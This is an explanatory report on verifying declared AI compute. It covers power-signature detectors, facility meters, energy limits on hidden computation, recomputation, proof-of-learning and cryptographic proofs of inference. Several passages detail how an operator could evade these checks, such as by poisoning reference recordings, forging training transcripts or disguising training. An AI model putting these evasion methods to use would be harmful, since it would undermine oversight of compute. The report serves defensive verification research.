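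The alternative is a signature check, in which the operator declares what its chips will run. The verifier records that work running on the operator's own hardware, then flags anything that does not match the recordings. The verifier needs no examples of forbidden work. An operator who wants to hide training must also make it look like one of the declared workloads, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

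Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying a state's workloads from measurements such as power use would probably be difficult. They thought temporary access to the operator's code could make it feasible, because the verifier would then have correctly labeled examples from the chips it was going to monitor.

Inspectors have a similar choice when they check whether an object is a nuclear warhead. With an attribute method, they measure whether it has agreed properties, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. With a template method, they compare its radiation with a recording from a warhead they believe to be genuine. A classifier resembles the attribute method, while a signature check resembles the template method and shares its weakness, which is that someone has to show that the reference is authentic. But one warhead template can serve for years because the design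 rarely changes, whereas an AI company often changes its models and software, and each change would require new recordings.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a signature check and tested it on an H200 with the same kind of probe. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the recordings into groups using random cutoffs. A recording that differs from the rest ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score.

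Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold, choosing the level that 5% of them exceeded. The monitor examined a five-second window every second and raised an alarm only if it flagged three of five consecutive windows. This prevented a single odd reading from causing an alarm.

In the main test, one day's recordings of declared inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That detection rate may be overstated, because 47 of the episodes began while an alarm was already on and Kimpson counted them as detected. In tests of individual windows, the check also flagged at least 99.9% of training under each of five kinds of disguise.

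A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip also found all 188 episodes, so the signature check was not clearly better at detecting training. But the classifier had learned from that chip's own declared work, which it could not have done if the verifier had trained it elsewhere. Kimpson also tried two classifiers released by Gargiulo and Kulp. They made different mistakes, and a verifier could not have known in advance which to expect. One caught the training that ran alongside inference but also flagged every recording of the chip reading prompts. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4% of those recordings but completely missed the best-hidden run.

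An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. But if an agreement required operators to declare every workload, the undeclared job could itself be a breach, as the undeclared piping at Fordow was.

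The test was small, using one chip and a model with 168 million weights, less than a thousandth of the size of the one in the earlier example. In the hardest case, the hidden training scored only slightly above the threshold. A real operator might serve dozens of models, and Kimpson did not test the check with a much longer list of declared workloads. Reinforcement learning would also be difficult to detect, because its rollouts might match the declared recordings of inference.

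### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check needs two sets of recordings of declared work, one to train the detector to recognize that work and one to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson deliberately introduced errors into each set.

When both sets contained only answer writing, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can tell that something is wrong and make new recordings.

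The result was much worse when idle recordings were missing from the first set but present in the second. The detector had not been trained on them, so it gave them high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on answer writing, so its results would have looked to the verifier like those from an honest operator.

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running some training while the verifier records what should be only declared work. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold. The threshold was set so that 5% of windows would exceed it. Training now made up just over 5% of the windows, so the threshold rose into the range of training scores, and detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero.

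The verifier can test for a silent failure by running known training on the chip, much as nuclear inspectors test an operator's scale with certified weights. A test with ordinary training would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of such training, but not the one with the 18 added windows, which still flagged more than 99% of it while missing the hidden run. The test has to resemble the disguised training the verifier is worried about, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training even though the detector does not.

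Kimpson advises witnessing the recording and making sure the operator cannot train during it. This requires controlling what the chip runs, which is far more intrusive than clamping a probe to a cable. Recording everything in one visit would not be enough either. In a rough check, references made from a few minutes of generating answers flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

The verifier could instead record the declared work on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues have suggested. The operator could not corrupt those recordings, but they might not match recordings from the operator's chips closely enough.

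### Following training's rhythm at a facility meter

A meter on a building's power supply could replace thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to detect training from the meter's readings. Their method relies on chips repeating the same cycle when they train together. Power is high while the chips calculate and falls by about 30% while they exchange gradients, roughly once a second in the paper's simulations.

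The simplest way to find a training run's rhythm is to look for extra variation in power draw at one frequency. But a slow chip, a congested network or a change in temperature can alter the length of the cycle, which spreads the signal over many frequencies. One such test found 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the rhythm as it moves, using a method that physicists also use to search for gravitational waves. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies. Software then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

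score = (sum of ln(S / M) − number of frequency steps) / number of frames.

S is the strength of the variation at the chosen frequency in a frame, and M is the median strength across all frequencies in that frame. If S is three times M, the frame adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the score. Moving to the next frequency subtracts 1, so the path follows a strong signal as it drifts but gains little by jumping between random peaks. One example of ordinary inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

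When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%, because each reading averaged together the high and low parts of the cycle.

The tracker also worked well against seven of eight disguises. The exception was varying the amount of work in each training step. The most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but a frontier run lasts for months and the verifier can combine the evidence from many windows. After a day, the tracker had caught 87% of these runs. This test would probably never have flagged 25 of the 200 simulated runs, because the evidence for them did not build up on average.

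The disguise also made training less efficient. When Kimpson and colleagues tried it on a model with 30 million weights, they needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings. If a 90-day frontier run needed 93% more computation, it would take about 174 days on the same chips. But nobody has measured the increase at that scale, and a state with spare chips might accept it.

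All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. This is a serious gap because the false alarm rate depends on how inference draws power. Servers that only read prompts, large batches of offline inference and a chip's power controls can also produce a regular cycle in power draw.

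The tracker searches only for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, so the six-second training step in the earlier example would fall outside this range. A verifier could search for slower cycles by using longer frames, but the method would still not cover training without a regular shared rhythm, including some reinforcement learning.

Batteries could also smooth the building's power use, and an operator might install them for the sake of the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

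### How many false alarms inspectors would face

A low error rate can still produce a lot of work for inspectors at a large site. The table applies four of the measured rates to a data center with 10,000 chips that is doing only permitted work.

| Detector | False alarms in the tests | At the same rate with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari's chip counters | About 3% of work that was not training | About 300 chips wrongly flagged in each check |
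| Kimpson's signature check | 1 alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip | About 1,100 alarms an hour |
| Kimpson and colleagues' facility meter, single windows | 1% of five-minute windows | About 3 windows a day for the whole building |
| The same meter, combining windows | 3 alarms in 2,000 simulated days | About 1 alarm every two years for the whole building |

Even the figure for the signature check may be too low for a busy data center, because the chip was idle for most of those 8.8 hours and spent only about 29 minutes generating answers. The monitor raised no alarms in those 29 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate could be as high as six alarms an hour on each chip.

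Inspectors could ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run should affect thousands of chips at once. But a software update that changed how every chip served customers could also set off false alarms across the whole building at once, and inspectors would have to find out whether the operator had merely forgotten to declare the update. A higher threshold would reduce the number of alarms, but more hidden training would go unnoticed.

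Confirming that training caused an alarm would not show how large the run was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) therefore uses power readings to estimate how much computation the chips could have done, regardless of the type of work.

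## How much hidden computation a power meter can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a data center's electricity use should limit how much computation it could have done. A facility meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues proposed for detecting the rhythm of training would also record that energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same three researchers calculate how much undeclared computation an operator could add before the energy total revealed it. They find that the operator could add a lot if there were few checks besides the meter.

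### Why one power reading fits many amounts of work

The paper models a chip's power as

P = r × F + P₀,

where r is the energy per operation, F is the number of operations per second and P₀ is the overhead, the power a chip draws whether or not it is calculating. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. If each operation takes one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), the chip is doing 220 trillion operations a second. If each takes two picojoules, it is doing 110 trillion. The meter reads 300 watts either way.

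The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy when its transistors switch, and different calculations switch different numbers of them. Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones. Multiplying zeros over and over switches very few transistors. Fetching numbers from distant memory uses additional energy. Chips also need a higher voltage to run at higher clock speeds, which raises the energy per operation.

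Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip than the H100. They ran the same kind of matrix multiplication in 60 ways, combining five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six sets of input values. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the input values by 1.88 and memory use by 1.04. They could not control the chip's clock speed, so they estimated from chip physics that voltage could change the energy by another factor of about 1.5. Across the 60 combinations, an operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules.

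The calculation already assumes a perfect meter, so a more accurate one would not solve this problem. The uncertainty remains because the verifier does not know how much energy each operation used.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The paper uses β (beta) for the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of C_max. C_max is the number of operations the machine could do during the observation period at its rated speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the operator might have hidden up to half that many operations.

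Let h be the share of C_max that the declared work uses. The verifier knows only that each declared operation cost somewhere between r_lo and r_hi, and that the overhead energy fell within a range of width ΔE. It has to accept any total that an honest operator could have reached with the most expensive declared work and the highest overhead. If the declared work and overhead actually used as little energy as possible, the energy left over is

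h × C_max × (r_hi − r_lo) + ΔE.

Dividing this by r_cov, the least energy that one extra hidden operation could take, gives the number of hidden operations it could have powered. Dividing again by C_max gives

energy limit = h(r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + ΔE / (r_cov × C_max).

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs g times as fast as the declared one, then

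capacity limit = g(1 − h).

β is the smaller of the two limits.

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the verifier had confirmed the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrowed its energy use to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. To find r_cov, they added increasing amounts of work to a fixed job and measured the rise in energy. The extra operations that used the least energy were on 8-bit numbers and took at least 0.51 picojoules each. The overhead could vary by 41.2 watts, mostly because a chip that has just finished a heavy job draws more power than a cold one. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so g is 2.

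Suppose the declared work uses 20% of the chip's capacity for an hour, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. That work could have used between 247 and 492 kilojoules, a difference of 245 kilojoules. The overhead adds 41.2 watts × 3,600 seconds, or 148 kilojoules. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the combined 393 kilojoules could power about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ hidden operations, or 69% of C_max. The chip's capacity would allow 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 times C_max, so energy is the tighter limit. β is therefore 0.69, which means the operator could have hidden more than three times as much work as it declared.

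| Declared utilization (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Declared work can mask hidden work, but it also takes up computing capacity that hidden work would need. β therefore peaks at 42% utilization and falls to zero when declared work uses the whole chip. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the 16-bit ones used to define C_max. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the peak. Ordinary training is already close to that peak. At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed for a frontier run, β would be about 0.99.

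### How much the researchers actually hid

The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also relies on Nvidia's published speeds, and the worst case falls to 0.91 at the speeds Kimpson and colleagues measured.

They therefore tested how much work they could hide on another A100 while keeping the total energy within the range expected from an honest job. They hid 0.19 of the machine's capacity when the declared work used 10% of it, and 0.41 when the declared work used 21.6%. In the second test, the highest energy reading came within 1% of the alarm threshold. The true worst case on this chip, for a meter combined with a check of the number format, is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

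The hidden operations in this test used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also measured 8-bit calculations from a layer of a real language model, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At 2.53 picojoules, the energy that ran 0.41 of a machine's worth of hidden operations would have run only about 0.09. The test proves that the meter can miss a large number of operations, but it is weaker evidence that an operator could hide the same amount of training.

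### Which checks bring the figure down

All these figures assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. If it did not run, the operator could use the energy and chip time set aside for it on other work, which β would not include. The verifier needs another method to rule this out.

The table shows how the worst case falls as the verifier adds checks and makes stronger assumptions. Each row keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

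| Added check or assumption | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes the clock speed and memory use | Not estimated |
| The verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a machine already in use | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work helps because the verifier can measure its energy use instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The β of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the verifier's chips and the operator's. That difference is plausible for identical chips, since four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might arise between chips from different manufacturers, β would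 be about 0.54.

The verifier also has to know the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the verifier can't rule out that the operator's chips ran at a different voltage from its own, and β would stay at about 1 even after the verifier repeated the work. Kimpson and colleagues say no deployable method exists for checking the clock. An antenna beside the chips might work, because circuits emit radio waves at their clock frequency, but they leave testing that to future research.

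The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what the operator wants to hide. Useful work probably uses more energy than multiplying zeros, but the researchers measured only two versions of one layer and do not claim that all useful work uses that much. A verifier could instead assume that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers are unsuitable for training a frontier model from scratch. That would reduce the initial 1.16 to 0.66, or the 0.34 to 0.23. This assumption suits the A100 better than newer chips, which can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

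Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the verifier had a trusted way to measure overhead directly, β could fall to 0.030.

These results may not carry over to a data center. The researchers tested one chip at a time and read its energy use from its own counter, which a hostile operator could falsify. An external meter would also register cooling and power supply losses, which would increase the uncertainty. The paper has no formula for many chips sharing one meter, where the operator could divide the declared work among the chips in different ways.

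### Could the operator still hide a frontier run?

The amount of hidden work that matters depends on the size of the data center. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s could do about 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 13% of their capacity. If the A100 results applied to the whole cluster, the run could be hidden at a β of 0.34 but not at 0.059.

With a million H100s, the same run would take only 1.3% of capacity, and even the strongest set of checks would not rule it out. They also would not rule it out on the smaller cluster over a whole year, when 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 3% of capacity. A verifier therefore cannot judge a β of 0.059 without knowing how many chips it covers and for how long.

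### How this compares with a nuclear material balance

Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting," in which a verifier estimates the total computation at a set of data centers and compares it with the declared uses. Ideally, the declared uses would account for all of it, but a high enough share would still show that the operator did little undeclared work at those sites.

The verifier has to compare the meter reading with a report that counts the same operations. A power meter measures the energy used by every operation a chip performs, including calculations that training software repeats to save memory. If a company reported only the operations its model requires, some of the measured energy would be unexplained even if the company had hidden nothing.

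The nuclear counterpart of this remainder is material unaccounted for (MUF). At a reprocessing plant, the expected error in MUF is about 1% of the plutonium processed, so it grows with throughput. On the A100, the uncertainty about each declared operation leaves enough energy for about two hidden ones, so more declared work also allows a larger unexplained remainder. But a chip fully occupied with declared work has no time left for hidden work, while a reprocessing plant's error is largest when the plant runs at full capacity.

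The uncertainty about computation is also much larger. With only a meter and a check of the number format, hidden computation could be nearly three times the declared work at the worst point. With every check in the table, it could be about 6% of the declared work. For comparison, a reprocessing plant with a 1% standard error has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of about 3.3% of its annual plutonium. The two percentages measure different things, because β is a worst case and the plant's figure is a statistical detection limit.

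Collecting more data helps nuclear inspectors more than it helps a verifier reading a data center's power meter. Some of the inspectors' errors are random and partly cancel over time. The verifier's uncertainty about energy per operation does not cancel, because an operator could run unusually low-energy calculations every day. A verifier who watched for twice as long would have to allow for twice as many hidden operations.

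Inspectors can also remeasure nuclear material later. Some plutonium decays, but they can calculate how much, and the rest must still exist. In 1996, the IAEA and Japan agreed to randomly sample liquid waste that had gone into the Tokai reprocessing plant's storage tanks in earlier years, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Japan later attributed about half of the plant's 206 kg shortfall to plutonium in the waste.

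When a seal or camera indicates a problem, the IAEA can also measure the material again as a last resort. If a power meter at a data center failed for a week, measuring the chips later would not show how many operations they had done. The energy would have left the building as heat. Hidden training would produce a set of weights, but the operator could copy them to a few storage drives and move them elsewhere.

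A verifier can check past computation only if someone keeps records of it. An AI operator could keep the code, data and saved weights from its declared jobs, much as a reactor operator keeps operating records, so that a verifier could later rerun some of those jobs. The records would help the verifier work out how much energy the declared work should have used, but not what used any additional energy the meter recorded.

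## Checking declared work by repeating it or proving it

A verifier with the operator's records can confirm that declared work ran, which a power meter cannot do. One method is recomputation, in which the verifier repeats some of the work on trusted chips and compares the results. Alternatively, the operator can supply a cryptographic proof that the work ran, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat any of it.

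### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how one government could use recomputation to check another's training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

Under the scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example. It copies the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, computes a hash of the copy, and stores the hash where only firmware can write. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash, so the operator cannot substitute other weights later. The timing has to be unpredictable because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

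The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). The verifier initially receives only hashes of the transcript.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. They check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the operator must produce the transcript of the run that produced the snapshot. The operator loads it into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier can test the transcript without seeing the data.

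The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next k training steps and compares its result, W′, with the operator's next checkpoint, W. The segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two lists of weights and ε allows for small numerical differences. Once the verifier accepts the transcript, it can add up the run's computation, check the training data and test the finished model.

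To stop an operator from reporting one long run as many short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate. A developer that builds on an existing model, as Cursor did, would have to supply the original model's transcript too.

### How many samples are enough

If a share p of the items contains evidence of a violation and the verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one is

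1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of an operator's chips took part in a forbidden run. Checking 100 chips at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and checking 300 gives 95%. This chance depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on how many the operator owns. However, a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet.

Some chips in the run may not have taken a snapshot. If each chip takes one every ten days on average, its chance of taking at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%, so p falls from 1% to 0.95%. Shavit included this adjustment in an estimate of how many chips inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

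| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Checks a year, operator with 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures assume the chips run at full speed. They also apply only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crossed the limit would not be incriminating. Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips faster than the H100 to detect runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

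The same formula applies to segments of a transcript. The 90-day run in the earlier example had about 1.3 million steps, so a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would divide it into 1,300 segments. If the operator had falsified 5% of them, repeating 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take about 460 chips for 90 days, compared with 10,000 for the original run. Saving checkpoints ten times as often would reduce this to 46 chips, but the operator would have to store roughly 31 petabytes instead of 3.

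Sampling is much less likely to catch a small violation. If the operator falsified only one of the 1,300 segments, the verifier would have less than a 5% chance of picking it. A frontier run leaves evidence on thousands of chips over several weeks, but a brief fine-tuning job on forbidden data might leave almost none.

### Forged transcripts

Shavit's method of checking transcripts came from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model. A thief who had only the finished weights would struggle to invent a believable training history.

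Later research demonstrated stronger forgeries. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the forger alters the training data so that made-up checkpoints appear to follow from one another. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) includes attacks in which a transcript passes verification even though honest training could not have produced at least one of its steps. Such a forgery can work if the forger can predict which steps the verifier will repeat.

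A state would be harder to stop than a thief because it would have the real transcript and could change selected parts of it. It might also spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit therefore set a stricter goal, "proof of training transcript", and left it as an open problem.

One defense is to have the operator submit a hash of its settings and data before training starts, so that it cannot adjust the data afterward to fit a false history. Shavit acknowledged that this does not work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during the run.

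*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines repeated segments with tests that take less computation and that the verifier can run on every segment, such as checks for sudden jumps in the model's error or in the size of the weight changes. The paper reports that its tests together catch all the attacks then known, which is weaker assurance than a proof that no forgery can succeed. Shavit suggested that verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger could never be sure of passing.

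Many existing chips lack the security features the scheme needs. An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can eventually defeat its firmware, so Shavit wanted inspectors to examine chips in person. Shavit also knew of no reliable way to separate AI training from other scientific computing, so some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator let inspectors monitor.

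### Honest chips that disagree

Recomputation is simpler for inference because the weights stay fixed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes an arrangement in which the operator commits to records of its work and keeps the originals. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the operator enters them into a secure environment that reveals only an agreed result.

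Repeating an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process it all at once, as a model does with a prompt. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the text.

Checking work by repeating it is difficult because two chips can run the same computation correctly and get different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. An AI chip may change the order of its additions when the number of users it is serving changes. *Hawkeye* (Badash,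 Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that different chip models also round differently.

A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model with random sampling turned off received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the operator's answer departs from what the verifier would have produced. A language model gives each possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. If both sides use the same seed, the number that determines the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token. The verifier calculates

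gap = highest total − total for the operator's token.

If the verifier's best token totals 7.31 and the operator's totals 7.29, the gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the range honest machines produce.

In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to four bits per weight, which an operator might use to save money. It was less reliable at detecting smaller changes. When honest operators could use either of two kinds of chip, the range of acceptable results widened, and a slight change to one model's randomness setting became harder to detect.

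Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed records of the model's internal calculations, which revealed the four-bit version after only two tokens. But such a record shows that the model processed the text, not that it generated it, so an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and submit a perfect record.

A verifier who tolerates noise when repeating a computation must decide how much to allow. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each type of operation, and *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) fixes the permitted difference before the work begins. As the second title suggests, taking more samples does not help catch an operator whose cheating stays below the threshold.

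Training is also harder to check by repeating it, because small errors accumulate from one step to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured the difference between original and repeated weights during fine-tuning. The difference stayed small but grew with the length of the repeated stretch. Frequent checkpoints shorten that stretch, so the test can be stricter and take less computation.

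### Reproducing the rounding errors

A verifier could avoid the need for a threshold by reproducing the operator's result exactly, including its rounding errors. *EigenAI* (2026) requires operators to use the same software versions and turn off features that give unpredictable results, so an honest rerun should match the original byte for byte. These restrictions can slow the chips down. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a loss of about 20% for an earlier method, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss with its own software.

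Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. Two chips of the same model gave identical results if they ran the same software in the same configuration and served the same number of requests at once. That number, the batch size, was the only important condition that changed during normal operation, so the operator would need to record only one extra integer per run. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

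The verifier may not need the same hardware to repeat the work. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, the results from four kinds of Nvidia chip. The main tests covered separate parts of a model with 4 billion weights, plus one complete pass through it. Much larger models, spread over many chips, would be a harder test.

Exact matching could also expose secret changes to the operator's software. Suppose an operator declares a program that takes 50 milliseconds per token but secretly runs one that takes 40, leaving 10 milliseconds per token for hidden work. A verifier that tolerates rounding differences might accept the output, but one that demands an exact match would probably catch the differences caused by adding numbers in another order.

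### Anthropic's FlashProve

Recomputation requires a trusted place to put the operator's weights. A zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof, lets the operator show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used.

The AI company Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model with a fingerprint of its weights, then proves that each response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements" and help customers confirm which model answered them.

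Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

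One H100 can process about 110 tokens a second while generating proofs, so a request takes roughly nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Generating the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as ordinary software needs. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this comparison is with reading a prompt of the same length. The ratio would be lower for writing an answer, because writing is slower than reading.

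An operator could commit to all its answers and prove only those the verifier chooses. If 10% of the answers came from an undeclared model, proving 50 answers chosen at random would give a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7 to 10% to the chip time for reading the same text.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the operator commits to a record of the whole calculation and the verifier inspects randomly chosen paths through it. This cuts the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but the verifier would miss any error outside the chosen paths.

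FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, and many real conversations are far longer. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic used formal verification software to prove that the written method is secure, but the proof does not guarantee that the working code matches that method exactly.

The proofs apply to a special version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and picks tokens without randomness. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from the ordinary version matched the special version's top choice at every token. An operator would therefore have to serve customers with the special version or accept a looser test that proves less.

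Even a perfect proof of inference would not show how the model was trained. An operator could train a model in a forbidden run, commit to its weights and then prove that every answer came from that model. To rule that out, the verifier would need to check the training separately.

### What else were the chips doing?

An operator could pass all of these inference checks and still run something else on the same chips. A valid proof or an exact rerun shows that a calculation took place, but the chip may have spent the next minute on an undeclared job. Shavit's scheme partly addresses this, because a random snapshot might capture the undeclared model, and the operator would then need a transcript for it. This works only if the firmware copies the right part of the memory.

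The verifier could instead try to account for all of a chip's time. If repeating an hour's declared work takes 51 minutes on an identical chip, nine minutes are unexplained. Some of that may be innocent waiting, so the important figure is the total across the data center. If 5% of the time on 100,000 H100s is unexplained, the operator has the equivalent of 5,000 spare chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With a million H100s, the unexplained 5% could reach it in about ten weeks.

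An operator would struggle to train a model in scattered spare minutes, because training needs many chips at the same time. Quiet nights are a bigger concern, since many chips could be idle at once. The verifier could require idle chips to be switched off or give them filler calculations with answers it can check, though filler would waste electricity.

Checking timing alone would miss some hidden inference. One fetch of the model's weights can serve many users, so an operator answering 100 declared users could add 100 hidden requests with little delay. Those requests could produce training data for a forbidden model.

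Cankaya's exact matching could expose many of these extra requests because they change the batch size, which usually changes the rounding. But some neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting the results when the chips were processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Timing is more useful for prompts that long, since extra prompts take extra time to process.

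Memory offers another check. Training the 200-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes about 3.2 terabytes of memory, or the full capacity of 40 H100s. If the declared work leaves 30 of a chip's 80 gigabytes free, the verifier could fill them with random numbers. At unpredictable times, it would ask for a hash of those numbers combined with a new one. The chip can read 30 gigabytes from its own memory in about nine milliseconds, but fetching them from another machine at 50 gigabytes a second would take 600. A late answer would suggest that the operator had moved the numbers to make room for something else. (Computer scientists use a similar test, called proof of secure erasure, on small devices.)

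This test would be awkward on a busy server because the memory needed for users' conversations changes constantly. The verifier would have to keep adjusting how much memory it filled, and the operator might want to keep some free for a sudden rise in demand. The hash calculation would also have to be fast enough that the verifier could detect a delay from a missed deadline.

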